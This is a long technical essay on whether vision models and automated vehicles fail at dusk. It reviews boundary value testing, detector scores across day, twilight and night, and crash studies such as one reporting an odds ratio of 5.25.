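On the same equinox evening at 50° north, a camera takes one picture on an unlit country road under a clear sky. It is 18:25 solar time, 20 minutes after sunset, and the formula puts the sun 4° below the horizon. In this example, a light meter on the road reads 30 lux, a plausible value for that time.

| Definition | Where the picture belongs |
|---|---|
| Day lasts from sunrise to sunset | Night |
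| Night begins at the end of civil twilight | Not yet night |
| British "hours of darkness" | Not yet dark, for another 10 minutes |
| Day lasts from 06:00 to 18:00 | Night |
| BSI taxonomy | Low-ambient light |
| US braking standard | Too dark for a daylight test, too bright for a dark one |
| BDD100K tags | Probably dawn/dusk, depending on the annotator |
| *WILDS* grouping | Non daytime |

If the road does have lamps, and they come on at that moment, the reading rises to 45 lux. The picture stays in the same category under the definitions based on the sun, the clock and the light level. But the annotator now sees glowing lamps against a dim sky and may well choose "night", even though the road is brighter than before.

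## Why a model can behave differently at dusk

A detector that processes the picture from 18:25 receives its pixels but none of the eight labels, so concentrating tests at dusk needs a justification. The argument is that faults in coded software cluster at boundaries, and that the cause of this clustering has a counterpart in trained models. On this argument, a tester with a limited budget should spend a disproportionate share of it at the boundary between day and night. Both premises are disputable, and the second is much weaker.

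### Faults at the boundaries of ordinary code

In *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection*, Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto (2022) present AutoBVA, a tool that looks for boundary values automatically. They conclude that experiments have not clearly shown how well boundary value analysis works.

In an early study, Hamlet and Taylor found random testing more effective than partition testing. Reid later compared boundary value analysis, equivalence partitioning and random testing on a real software project, and found boundary value analysis better at finding faults than the other two. Yin and colleagues listed by hand the important ways in which inputs could differ, spread their tests widely over those differences, and also did better than random testing. Hubner and colleagues got their best results by placing half the tests at the edges of partitions and half inside them.

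Of these, only Reid's result directly supports the premise, and it comes from a single project. Yin and colleagues' method works better with a careful description of the inputs, whether or not the tests are at a boundary. Hubner and colleagues scored their tests by the number of artificial faults caught, so the result depends partly on which faults were chosen. For example, a mistake like the one in the age program shows up only at the boundary.

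The theory is stronger, but only for certain kinds of fault. Zhu and Bayley (2021), in *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing*, describe work from the early 1980s on rules with *N* numerical inputs. Suppose the correct border is a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions), and the programmer has drawn a border parallel to it but in the wrong place. White and Cohen's strategy finds the mistake with *N* tests on the border and one near it. Clarke and colleagues used *N* tests on the border and *N* near it, which also catches a border drawn at the wrong angle. With two inputs, the first strategy needs three tests and the second needs four. So few tests are enough only on the assumption that the programmer got the border nearly right.

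### Nobody wrote a comparison at nightfall

That assumption fails for a trained model. Zhu and Bayley object that the method needs two borders, one in the specification and one in the program, and that a tester usually has neither.

They also looked at a case where they did know the right border. They wrote a small classifier by hand, used it to label 5,000 random points, and trained several kinds of model on those points. The models' borders differed from the original in more complicated ways than a shift or a tilt. Three or four tests designed to catch a shift could easily miss such errors.

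Dobslaw and Feldt (2024), in *Automated Boundary Identification for Machine Learning Classifiers*, take the opposite view, that a trained model is still software and can be tested as such. A tester who runs the model on enough inputs can find where its output changes.

This doesn't require a specification either. Dobslaw, de Oliveira Neto and Feldt (2020), in *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis*, distinguish the boundary people expect from the one a program has, and look for the latter by running the program. They tried this on the date library of the programming language Julia, whose latest official date lies in a year with 15 digits. The library also accepted the next day, which should have been out of range. When they raised the year by one instead, it accepted the date without an error but gave the day as 28 instead of the 31 they had entered. A person still has to judge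 whether such behaviour is acceptable.

Dobslaw and Feldt applied a similar search to decision trees, models that reach an answer through a series of simple questions. They trained the trees on seven small datasets, including ones about Titanic passengers and wines. For all seven, they found boundary pairs (very similar inputs with different outputs), and each search took milliseconds. However, none of the trees used more than 13 input values, whereas a photograph may have millions.

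The reply supports testing near decision boundaries, but it gives no reason to test at dusk. Zhu and Bayley write that a model's errors "must also occur around the borders between sub-domains", and their sub-domains are the model's classes, such as pedestrian and no pedestrian. Day and night are not classes of a pedestrian detector, and the right answer is the same in both. The claim is also too strong, because a detector could wrongly give the man kneeling in the road a score of 0.02, far from the threshold. Extra tests at dusk are justified only if something makes failures more likely in that light.

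### Too few pictures of dusk

One possible reason is that the training set contains few images of dusk. Training reduces the average error over all the training images, and only about 7% of those in BDD100K show dawn or dusk. Suppose a change to the weights raises the error by 5 units on each dawn or dusk image and lowers it by 1 unit on every other image. In a batch of 100 images with 7 from dawn or dusk, the error rises by a total of 35 units on those 7 and falls by a total of 93 on the rest. The average error falls, so training will tend to make the change even though the model gets worse at dusk.

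Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection*, trained one type of detector on different parts of BDD100K and tested each version on dawn and dusk images. They followed the experimental settings of *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection with Prototype-based Mean-teacher* (2023), which is also the source of the image counts below. The scores are average precision over ten kinds of object, multiplied by 100.

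| Labelled training images | Score at dawn and dusk |
|---|---|
| 27,971 night | 32.9 |
| 36,728 day and 27,971 night | 36.1 |
| 36,728 day | 42.8 |
| 5,027 dawn or dusk | 43.0 |
| All of these | 50.8 |

About 5,000 dusk images were as useful as nearly 37,000 daytime ones. Adding them to the day and night images enlarged the collection by only 8% but raised the score by 14.7 points, so the dusk images seem to contain information that the day and night images lack.

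There are two reasons for caution. Adding night images to the day images lowered the score, which suggests that this detector performed poorly with mixed training data in general. Without scores on day and night test images, we also can't tell whether the detector did worse at dusk than at other times. It may be possible to fix the shortage without labelling the dusk images. Lee and colleagues' own method reached 53.7 with unlabelled dusk images, although it also used depth estimates and text descriptions.

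Training a model further in one lighting condition can make it perform worse in another. In *DarkDriving* (2026), a detector trained on general photographs had an average precision of 0.316 for cars at night. After further training on daytime driving images, its average precision at night was 0.166. This result is for night, but tuning a model on noon pictures could do similar harm at dusk.

### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

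A collection might also contain plenty of examples of each feature that appears at dusk, but not together, such as a visible car body with lit headlamps. By day a car has a visible body and usually no bright lamps, while at night it may be little more than two headlamps. *IMMVP* (2019) describes a road-object detector and treats day and night appearances as so different that the training data had six labels instead of three: vehicle, pedestrian and rider, each in a day and a night version. The scoring merged the two versions.

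A car at dusk can have lit lamps and a visible body under a bright sky. With labels like these, a model might give "day vehicle" and "night vehicle" 0.45 each. If the system applied a threshold of 0.5 before merging the labels, it would miss the car. The extra clues might just as well make the car easier to find. Lamps evidently help with some tasks. When *WILDS* tested models only on identifying which kinds of object were present, the models did slightly better on non-daytime images than on a mixture. The researchers suggest that tail lights are easy to recognise at night, even if it is harder to draw an accurate box around the car.

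Some older traffic cameras made more false reports at dusk than at noon. *Evaluation of Video Detection Systems* (Medina, Benekohal and Chitturi, 2009) tested three commercial products side by side at a junction in Rantoul, Illinois. Each reported a vehicle when something activated a zone marked on the camera image. The dusk sample was ten minutes from each of 20 days, and the researchers checked the errors by eye. At the stop line, the share of Autoscope's reports that were false rose from 3.5% at cloudy noon to 33.7% at dusk, mainly because headlights from one lane activated the zone in the next. The rise was smaller for Peek, from 7.0% to 12.2%, and not statistically significant for Iteris.

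Headlights sometimes reduced false reports. In the zones about 250 feet before the junction, Peek's false reports fell from 6.1% to 1.3% at dusk, apparently because the headlights of turning vehicles shone past the neighbouring zone. False reports also increased at night in some zones, so headlights may matter more than the combination of headlights and fading daylight.

Low sun had a clearer effect. On sunny mornings, when long shadows reached into neighbouring lanes, false reports at the stop line rose for all three products, and Iteris's rate rose from 5.7% to 20.7%. These figures show that shadows can cause false reports, but not how large the effect is today, because a modern neural network may be much better at ignoring shadows.

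Mixed colours of light are another possible cause. At dusk the sky gives bluish light while many street lamps give yellowish light. A camera usually applies one colour correction to the whole picture, so it can't correct for both, and a white van may come out blue on one side and orange on the other. The comparisons by Medina and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues can't isolate this effect, because colour wasn't the only thing that changed.

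### The camera changes too

The longer exposures that keep a camera's pictures bright at nightfall also blur moving objects. A car passing at 50 km/h moves 1.4 cm during an exposure of a thousandth of a second, but 46 cm during a thirtieth. A video camera that takes 30 frames a second can't expose a frame for longer than that. Once it reaches this limit, it has to raise the gain, which amplifies the signal and the noise together. At some light level, the blur stops growing and the noise starts to grow instead, even though the daylight fades smoothly.

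Many security and wildlife cameras have a filter that blocks infrared light from the sensor by day. When the light falls below a set level, the camera moves the filter aside, switches on an infrared lamp and records in shades of grey. The model then receives a very different kind of picture from one minute to the next.

*ShadowWolf* (2025), a study of wildlife cameras, shows how much the equipment can affect a result. On 806 daytime images, a detector from the YOLO family found 560 of 1,098 animals, a recall of 51%. The researchers expected worse results at night, but on 334 night images a score combining precision and recall generally improved. They attribute this to the infrared lamp, which reaches only 15 metres. Distant animals, which are hard to detect by day, presumably didn't show up in the night images at all. A tester comparing the day and night scores might conclude that the detector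 works better in the dark, when it actually had easier animals to find. Comparing whole days with whole nights also can't show what happens while the camera is switching modes.

Traffic engineers have seen cameras fail more abruptly. Middleton, Longmire and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Stop Line Detection Using Video Imaging Detectors*, list loss of contrast in the camera image as a known problem. This loss puts the traffic signal into a fallback mode called max recall, which gives a lane its longest green phase even if no one is waiting.

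### Two models and a switch

A developer may also train one model for day and another for night, and write code that switches between them when the light falls below a set level. This case is the closest to the age program, because the code explicitly compares the light level with a threshold. The threshold can be wrong, and both models can be weak in the light around it.

In *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts*, Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of YOLO detectors in this way, one on daytime and one on night images from BDD100K. In one pair, the day detector scored 58.0 on dusk images and the night detector 51.0 (again average precision multiplied by 100). Switching to the night detector too early would lower the score by about 7 points, starting with the first frame after the switch.

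Pavlitska and colleagues' system runs both detectors, and a small additional network sets how much weight each gets for a given picture. At dusk the network gave more weight to the day detector, and the combination scored 58.4, slightly better than the day detector alone. With a larger pair of detectors, replacing the network's weights with equal, fixed ones lowered the dusk score from 59.4 to 57.8. The team didn't build a hard switch between detectors, so the drop at such a switch is an inference from the separate scores.

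Traffic engineering does have hard switches. Middleton and colleagues developed separate signal settings for day, night and the transition between them, partly because cameras respond to headlights before the vehicle arrives. In earlier tests that they summarise, 15 of 16 cameras reported arriving vehicles at significantly different times by day and by night. Three sets of settings require two switches each evening, one at each boundary of the transition period.

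### Dusk as middle ground

The strongest rival view is that dusk is just an intermediate light level, so a model should do worse at dusk than by day and better than at night. Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Dark Model Adaptation*, built a training method on this idea. Their model, which had learned only from labelled daytime images, assigned every pixel to a class such as road, car or sky. They recorded five drives through Swiss cities and suburbs, each running from daylight into full night, and sorted the frames by stage of twilight.

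The model first labelled the civil twilight pictures, and the researchers retrained it on those pictures and labels together with the daytime images. They repeated this for nautical and then astronomical twilight. On 50 hand-labelled night images, the model's average overlap with the correct regions rose from 35.2% to 38.6%, 39.9% and 41.6% after the three stages. Retraining on all the twilight pictures at once gave only 39.1%, so the gradual approach helped, as expected if each stage resembles the next.

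Dai and Van Gool assume that twilight resembles both day and night more than day and night resemble each other. That can be true even if twilight doesn't lie directly between them. If day and night are 10 units apart and dusk is 7 units from each, dusk is almost 5 units from the straight line between them. Lit lamps under a bright sky could account for that distance. Dai and Van Gool also tested on night images, so their scores don't show how the model did at dusk.

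Pavlitska and colleagues' results fill that gap and support the rival view. Besides the specialised pairs, the team trained eight detectors on day and night images together, with none from dawn or dusk. All eight scored lower at dusk than by day but higher than at night, with averages of 56.3 by day, 55.9 at dusk and 53.7 at night. The drop from day to dusk was less than one point for every detector. Pavlitska and colleagues call detection at dusk "systematically lower", which is true only in comparison with day.

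This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a shortage of dusk images makes a model perform poorly at dusk, because these detectors were trained on no dusk images. It doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues, though, because more dusk images might have raised the dusk scores well above 55.9, and Lee and colleagues' own detectors might also have had no dip at dusk. Dusk images may still be worth adding for a developer who wants a better model, even though a tester has less reason to expect failures at dusk.

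An average over a broad tag can still hide a narrow problem. If the model scored 30 points lower on a tenth of the dusk pictures, the dusk score would drop by roughly 3 points, to about the level of night. The results rule that out, unless the remaining dusk pictures were easier than daytime ones. If the same drop affected only one dusk picture in a hundred, the dusk score would fall by about 0.3 points, too little to notice in these figures.

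### Three curves

The accounts predict different shapes for a graph of performance against light. If dusk is simply intermediate, the curve changes smoothly from day to night. If dusk is short of training images or full of unfamiliar combinations, the curve dips in the transition band and recovers on the dark side. If a camera or a system switches at a threshold, the curve has a sudden step there. With invented figures for recall, the three might look like this:

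| Illuminance | Smooth decline | Dip | Step at 10 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 lux | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 300 lux | 87% | 88% | 90% |
| 30 lux | 83% | 60% | 90% |
| 3 lux | 79% | 77% | 75% |
| 0.3 lux | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A tester with only day and night pictures would get 90% and 75% in all three cases. Putting the middle three rows into one category, as the BSI taxonomy would, gives averages of 83%, 75% and 85%. That reveals the dip but barely separates the smooth decline from the step. To tell those two apart, the tester needs pictures taken at many closely spaced light levels, each with a meter reading instead of a tag.

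The pictures also have to differ only in their light. Dusk may coincide with the evening rush hour, when there are more cars and many are partly hidden behind others. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* found that the size and density of objects vary between kinds of street, and that these differences explain part of the apparent effect of recording conditions. A simulator avoids this problem because it can change the time of day without changing the traffic. *SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) provides simulated driving data in which the time of day changes continuously. Such data can reveal a sudden change caused by the camera only if the simulated camera switches as a real one does.

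Each kind of object needs its own curve. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* also compared predictions of a detector's behaviour with its typical behaviour in different settings. For vehicles, this comparison confused day and night in at most 3% of cases. For people, the predictions for 46% of the night images from cities were closest to the detector's typical behaviour on a highway by day. Some curves rise towards night. The system in *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) detected flashing blue lights more than 91% of the time by day and more than 99% at night, when they stood out better.

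Two gradual changes can also combine to produce a dip in detection at dusk. As the light fades, a car's body gets harder to see, while its lamps get easier to see once the driver has switched them on. In between, neither the body nor the lamps may be visible enough for a model to detect the car. If that is the cause, detection should dip for cars with their lamps off but not for cars with their lamps on in the same light. Detection of pedestrians, who carry no lamps, should simply decline as the light fades.

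Changing the system is a more direct way to find the cause than collecting more pictures of the same evening. If the developer raises the switching threshold from 10 lux to 20, a step in performance caused by the switch will move with it. If a dip comes from having too few dusk images in the training set, adding more should make it shallower. A smooth decline would probably remain after both changes. In that case, performance is lowest at the dark end of the operational design domain, so a tester looking for failures would do better to test there than at dusk.

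## What has been measured at dusk and dawn

In most tests that score a vision model by day, at dusk and at night, the dusk score lies between the other two, and none of the tests shows a dip at dusk. These results fit a smooth decline, but most of the tests compare only three broad light levels, too few to tell a smooth decline from a sudden step. One study of crash records seems to conflict with these results, because it puts the odds of a crash at dawn or dusk 5.25 times as high for automated vehicles as for human drivers. But that figure rests on about 14 automated-vehicle crashes and does not measure how well a camera model detects anything.

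### Real photographs of dusk

Most of the scores for real dusk photographs come from Pavlitska and colleagues, who tested detectors on 3,939 dawn or dusk images from BDD100K. The validation set contains only a fifth as many such images, so the team presumably also used images from the training set, which it could do because it trained no detector on dusk images.

The eight pairs of day and night detectors, the eight detectors trained on both kinds of image and two ways of combining each pair make 40 sets of scores. The dusk score lies between the day and night scores in 37 of them and above both in the other three. Those three all involve the same day-trained detector, so they are closer to one exception than to three. The averages over the eight detectors of each kind are:

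| Training images | Day | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day and night | 56.3 | 55.9 | 53.7 |
| Day only | 56.3 | 55.0 | 46.3 |
| Night only | 45.3 | 47.0 | 51.0 |

All three rows fit a smooth change from day to night, with scores rising for the detectors trained only on night images. For the day-trained detectors, dusk was much closer to day than to night: they lost 1.3 points between day and dusk and another 8.7 between dusk and night. An earlier study, *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2021), also suggests that dusk in BDD100K is closer to day. In its experiments, detectors adapted to dusk with unlabelled dusk images did better when their labelled images came from daytime than when they came from night.

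The tags may be part of the reason. If annotators tagged images from the darker part of twilight as "night", those images count towards the night score, which could obscure a steep or abrupt drop in performance late in the evening.

Pavlitska and colleagues also counted the boxes that only one detector of a pair drew. They found 8.6 per image by day, 7.7 at dusk and 7.2 at night. The detectors disagreed about more boxes by day than at dusk, although the researchers interpret the dusk figure as a sign of greater ambiguity.

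### Six tasks in a simulated evening

Sun and colleagues tested models for six tasks on SHIFT, their simulated driving dataset. Each model had been trained only on clear daytime scenes. In the tests below, the weather stayed clear and only the time of day changed.

| Task | Measure | Day | Dawn or dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | Average precision | 46.9 | 37.3 | 15.4 |
| Outlining each object | Average precision | 39.3 | 30.7 | 13.1 |
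| Labelling every pixel | Overlap with the true regions | 83.6 | 60.8 | 42.8 |
| Tracking objects | Tracking accuracy | 56.2 | 44.7 | 16.5 |
| Estimating distance | Error | 9.6 | 19.7 | 27.9 |
| Estimating motion | Error in pixels | 2.26 | 4.17 | 8.85 |

Performance on all six tasks got worse from day to dusk and again from dusk to night (the last two rows are errors, so higher is worse). This again fits the smooth decline, but the pace differed between tasks. The detector's drop from day to dusk was 30% of its drop from day to night, while for the model that labels pixels it was 56%. A tester therefore can't assume that a curve measured for one task applies to another. The detector did worse at dusk than in daytime rain (41.3), but much better than in daytime fog (21.0).

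Sun and colleagues also measured calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. A model that is 90% confident about a group of pixels but right about only 60% of them has a gap of 30 percentage points. They did this for pixel labelling on both SHIFT and BDD100K, again with models trained on clear daytime images. Using the model's ordinary confidence scores, they found these errors:

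| Dataset | Day | Dawn or dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT (simulated) | 3.3% | 43.7% | 64.7% |
| BDD100K (real) | 9.6% | 10.6% | 48.6% |

In the simulation, most of the decline in performance from day to night had occurred by dusk, whereas almost none had in the real photographs. Sun and colleagues conclude that findings from their simulation carry over to real data. The order of the three conditions does carry over, but the position of dusk between day and night doesn't, at least for this measure. The simulated dusk may be darker than what annotators of real photographs call dusk. Checking this would require illuminance readings for both.

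The real figures include only three data points, too few to show how the error changes between them. The error hardly changes from day to dusk and then rises by 38 points, which could fit either a steep but smooth curve or a step somewhere after the last picture tagged as dusk.

SHIFT contains material that could separate the two. Conditions change gradually in 600 of its sequences, and about a quarter of these run from day to night and back, the shortest in 40 seconds. Sun and colleagues' main experiments with these sequences instead test ways to adapt a pixel-labelling model to new conditions. One method adjusts the model on every frame as the light fades. The adjusted model labelled night scenes better than before, but it did not regain its original daytime accuracy when daylight returned. A developer using such a method would have to test the following dawn as well as the dusk.

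They also compared adapting the model to night in one step with adapting it through intermediate stages. The one-step method reached an overlap of 45.3, and the gradual method reached 47.3. Dai and Van Gool had already found that gradual adaptation worked better with real twilight images.

### Fading light at a racetrack

Fursa, Fandi and colleagues (2021) measured a much steeper fall in *Worsening Perception*, in an experiment with a driverless racing car that finds its way between traffic cones. They tested the car's cone detector, a small, fast version of YOLO trained on more than 1,000 photographs of laps in daylight. They photographed the cones in good light and then at intervals as the light faded, and labelled every cone by hand.

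| Conditions | Images | Cones | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright but overcast | 224 | 1,827 | 0.793 |
| Late afternoon | 221 | 1,768 | 0.639 |
| Sunset | 206 | 1,548 | 0.273 |
| Dusk | 213 | 1,489 | 0.043 |
| Night | 104 | 774 | 0.010 |

The "night" label is surprising, because those images were taken only 20 minutes after the late-afternoon ones, on a winter's day. In Oxford, where most of the team works, civil twilight lasts at least 33 minutes year-round. If the track was nearby and the late-afternoon images were taken before sunset, the "night" images were taken during civil twilight, and an annotator for BDD100K might have tagged them as dusk. The whole collapse would then have occurred within what other datasets treat as a single category.

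Fursa and colleagues also darkened the bright images in software by increasing amounts. They describe the fall in precision as approximately exponential, meaning that each equal step of dimming multiplies the score by about the same factor. In the real evening, the score at successive stages was 81%, 43%, 16% and 23% of its value at the stage before. The stages have no light readings and may not be equal steps, so these percentages cannot show whether the decline was exponential. They fit the smooth decline better than the other two curves, because the score does not recover on the dark side, as it would in a dip, and the loss is spread over several stages instead of occurring in one.

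Why this detector failed so badly is unclear, given that Pavlitska and colleagues' day-trained detectors lost only 1.3 points at dusk. Fursa and colleagues partly blame the daylight training, but the BDD100K detectors were also trained on daytime images. Other factors could matter: the cones have no lamps, the model was small, and about a thousand photographs of one kind of track are much less varied than BDD100K's daytime images.

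*Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras* (Tung, Kelleher and colleagues, 2018) reports how a detector performed on a parked black pickup truck in three images taken an hour apart. At 8 p.m. the detector's box had an overlap of 0.67 with the true box and a confidence of 0.8. At 9 p.m. the overlap was 0.36 and the confidence 0.64, which counts as a miss under the usual rule that the overlap must be at least 0.5. At 10 p.m., with only street lighting left, the detector did not find the truck.

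Three images are weak evidence for this apparently smooth decline, because a picture of the truck taken a second later might have given a different answer. In the same study, Tung and colleagues took one image per second from three cameras and compared the detector's counts with a person's. In an alley where two cars stayed in view, the detector sometimes reported one. At a café where one person stayed in view for about 12 seconds, it reported none, one or two.

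The larger comparison covers only day and night. The detector found 80% of cars by day and 12% at night, and 60% of people by day and 6% at night. It also mistook street lamps for headlights at night and reported cars that weren't there.

### Comparisons without twilight

Newer work also often covers only day and night. The most carefully matched images come from *DarkDriving*. An automated car drove the same routes by day and by night at about 9 miles per hour, on a closed test ground with parked cars in fixed positions. The researchers kept 9,538 day-night pairs of images, each pair taken from the same spot to within a few centimetres. At night they varied the street lamps and the parked cars' headlamps to produce 12 lighting conditions. The paper describes no twilight images.

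It also gives detection scores only for the night images, so there are no daytime scores to compare them with. The results do show that night images can contain more information than a detector uses. The detector tuned on daytime images scored 0.166 on the original night images and 0.550 after another model brightened them to resemble their daytime partners. The same driving method would suit dusk very well, because a car that repeated one route every few minutes from before sunset until dark would give closely spaced measurements with the same objects in view.

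*Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) compares real day and night images from BDD100K but gives no separate results for dusk. A detector trained on day images had an average precision of 0.711 by day and only about 0.07 at night. After training on both, it scored 0.694 by day and 0.445 at night. Pavlitska and colleagues' day-trained detectors lost about 10 points from day to night on images from the same collection, while this one lost 64. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the detector and how its developers trained it, and a tester can't infer it from the dataset or the light level. Because the results cover only day and night, they also fit all three curves.

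Some objects are easier to detect at night than by day. In static tests with a small emergency light, the system in *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* detected the light equally well by day and night at 10 and 20 metres. At 50 metres, it detected the light 22.9% of the time by day and 93.1% at night. These tests can't confirm that detection rises smoothly through dusk, though that would be the natural guess.

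### How 14 crashes gave an odds ratio of 5.25

Crash records are a different kind of evidence because they cover whole vehicles in real traffic. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 accidents involving vehicles with some automation with about 35,000 involving ordinary human-driven vehicles. In the first group, 1,099 vehicles had systems designed to drive by themselves, and 1,001 had driver-assistance systems that a person must supervise.

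In a simple comparison of the raw data, 3.5% of the automated vehicles' accidents happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of the human-driven vehicles'. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so these shares give odds of 0.036 and 0.051. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.70.

Abdel-Aty and Ding then tried to make the comparison fairer, since automated vehicles may drive on different roads and at different hours. They matched each of 548 California accidents involving vehicles designed to drive themselves with five human-driven accidents on the same type of road, at the same place or a similar one within five miles, on the same day of the week and at the same time of day. Medical researchers use this method, called a matched case-control design, to compare each patient with a few similar people who don't have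 the disease.

The calculation compares accidents only within each set of six. Suppose exactly one of the six happened at dusk. If the type of vehicle made no difference, the chance that this was the automated vehicle's accident would be one in six, or 17%. With an odds ratio of *θ*, the chance is

*θ* / (*θ* + 5)

which for 5.25 comes to 51%. The software looks for the value of *θ* that best fits all the sets together. A set in which all six accidents happened at dusk, or none did, has no effect on the result.

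The best-fitting value was 5.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.55 to 10.79. The interval excludes 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation if the rest of the model is right. But it is wide because few accidents contribute to it. Abdel-Aty and Ding's supplement lists 14 of the 548 accidents (2.55%) as happening at dawn or dusk. It doesn't give the share for the 2,740 matched human-driven accidents.

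That missing number matters because, if *θ* were a plain odds ratio, a value of 5.25 would mean that only about 0.5% of the matched human-driven accidents happened at dawn or dusk, a tenth of the share in the full human data. A matched and adjusted ratio doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, but for the ratio to go from below 1 to above 5, either the matched accidents must have included very few at dawn or dusk, or the statistical adjustments must have changed the result greatly.

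Matching accidents by time of day is an odd choice for studying twilight in particular. If all six accidents in a set had happened at the same minute on the same date, the light would have been the same for all of them, and the researchers could have learned nothing about dusk from that set. A set is useful only if its accidents differ enough in date or time for the light to differ. A crash at 18:00 can happen in daylight, at dusk or in the dark, depending on the season. The estimate may therefore depend on the months in which each group's accidents happened, or on how much the times within a set differed.

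The model also adjusts for ten other factors, including the type of collision and how badly people were hurt. Both are partly results of the accident, so if poor light changes either one, adjusting for it can distort the estimated effect of the light. In support of the result, Abdel-Aty and Ding report that a different model of the full data, without matching, also linked dawn and dusk to automated vehicles, but they don't print its coefficients.

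### Reporting rules and missing miles

Abdel-Aty and Ding write that accidents with automated vehicles "occur more frequently" at dawn or dusk, but their data contain only accidents, so their odds ratio compares the mix of accidents rather than accident rates. Automated vehicles can have a larger share of their accidents at dawn or dusk than human drivers do and still be safer in all conditions. Suppose both groups drive the same distance as each other in each kind of light. Human drivers have 10 accidents at dusk and 190 at other times, while automated vehicles have 5 and 19. The odds ratio is then 5, although the automated vehicles have half as many accidents at dusk.

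To learn which group is more likely to crash at dusk, an analyst would need to know how many miles each group drove at dusk. Abdel-Aty and Ding agree that accident rates can't be compared directly because the two groups' exposure is so unequal, and they propose the matched design as a solution. Matching makes the surrounding traffic more similar but doesn't provide the missing mileage.

In a conference paper, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, similarly complain that public records such as the US government's crash reports lack necessary measures of exposure, including miles travelled. They are correct, but Waymo benefits when people doubt unfavourable comparisons. It is also one of the few organisations that could supply the missing data, since it could presumably work out from its own trip logs how far its cars drive at each solar elevation.

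The two groups also follow different reporting rules. California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report any crash that causes damage, however slight, while many minor collisions between human drivers are never reported to the police. The supplement lists 150 accidents in about 6 million automated miles in 2022, or 25 per million miles. Its figures for human drivers in 2019 work out at about 0.5 per million miles, but they include only accidents that injured or killed someone. The difference therefore doesn't mean that human drivers are 50 times safer.

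A lower reporting threshold doesn't by itself produce an excess at dusk. It would if minor bumps were especially common then, for instance in slow evening traffic, because the automated group would include all of them and the human group would not.

A simpler problem is that different people choose the labels. Companies write the reports for automated vehicles, and police officers write most of those for human drivers. Both choose between "daylight", "dusk" and "dark" as freely as an annotator labelling a photograph. If company staff chose "dusk" for a few accidents that a police officer would have called "dark", that could noticeably change an estimate based on 14 accidents.

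### Crashes by time of day and by type

Two more recent studies deal with some of these problems, but neither isolates twilight. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, accounts for mileage. It compares Waymo's crashes over 127 million driverless miles with human crash rates in the four counties where the company operates most, using traffic data to estimate how much people drive at each hour. Human crash rates were highest between midnight and 3:59 a.m. The Waymo fleet had significantly fewer crashes with injuries or airbag deployments in every period examined. Its rate of crashes with any injury was 82% lower than that of human drivers at the same places and times.

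Each named period is four hours long. Civil twilight in San Francisco lasts about half an hour, an eighth of a period, and moves from one period to another with the seasons. Suppose Waymo's cars crashed at 5.25 times the human rate during twilight and at 18% of the human rate for the rest of the period. If the miles were evenly spread, their rate for the whole period would still be 81% of the human rate. A lower rate in every period therefore neither shows nor rules out a serious problem at dusk.

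*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the share of crashes of each type for automated vehicles and human drivers, without using mileage. Jang used a language model to sort crashes from the companies' written accounts into the categories of a national sample of police reports. The comparison covers 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024. Collisions in which one vehicle turns across another's path and crashes involving only one vehicle each made up a smaller share for automated vehicles than for human drivers.

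The language model also had to choose a lighting category for each crash, and one option was dawn or dusk. Jang uses lighting as a control in part of the analysis but reports no result for twilight. The study mentions the 5.25 figure but does not test it.

It does show how much reporting rules can matter. Depending on the definition, only 12% to 36% of the 828 crashes were serious enough to count as likely police reports. Under one definition, which included any crash after which a vehicle was towed, crashes while reversing seemed to be 10.3 times as large a share for automated vehicles as for human drivers. But companies often tow an automated vehicle because it can't resume driving by itself. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes were left in the automated group. The ratio of 5 from 14 accidents therefore deserves some caution, since a towing policy had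 produced a ratio of 10.

### From a crash to the camera

Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that cameras and other sensors may adapt too slowly to changing light, or that shadows and reflections may interfere with them at dawn and dusk. They can't test this with their data. Luis Ignacio Hojas of the Polytechnic University of Madrid noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024) that the statistics lack detail about the systems involved and the problems in the accidents.

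The automation may not have been driving in many of these accidents, because the records include self-driving vehicles in "conventional mode", with a person in control. Of the 67 accidents in which a self-driving vehicle rear-ended a human-driven one, 72% happened in that mode. In another 252 accidents, the human-driven vehicle rear-ended the self-driving one. If a collision of that kind happens at dusk, the human driver may be the one who failed to see well enough.

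Even when the automation was in control, a missed detection is only one possible cause. The camera model may have detected the other vehicle while the software that plans the car's movements wrongly predicted that vehicle's next move. Many of these vehicles also carry radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with its own laser light, and neither depends on daylight. Abdel-Aty and Ding credit such sensors for a low odds ratio in rain (0.335), and the sensors should also help when the light fades.

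An investigator would need the vehicle's recordings to attribute a crash to the camera model. They would have to show that the automation was driving, that the detector missed or misplaced the object, and that the other sensors didn't compensate for the error. They would then have to replay the event with the correct detection to see whether the vehicle would have braked or steered in time. Repeating that replay with the scene relit as noon would show whether dusk contributed to the crash.

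## Designing the test set: points, numbers and expected results

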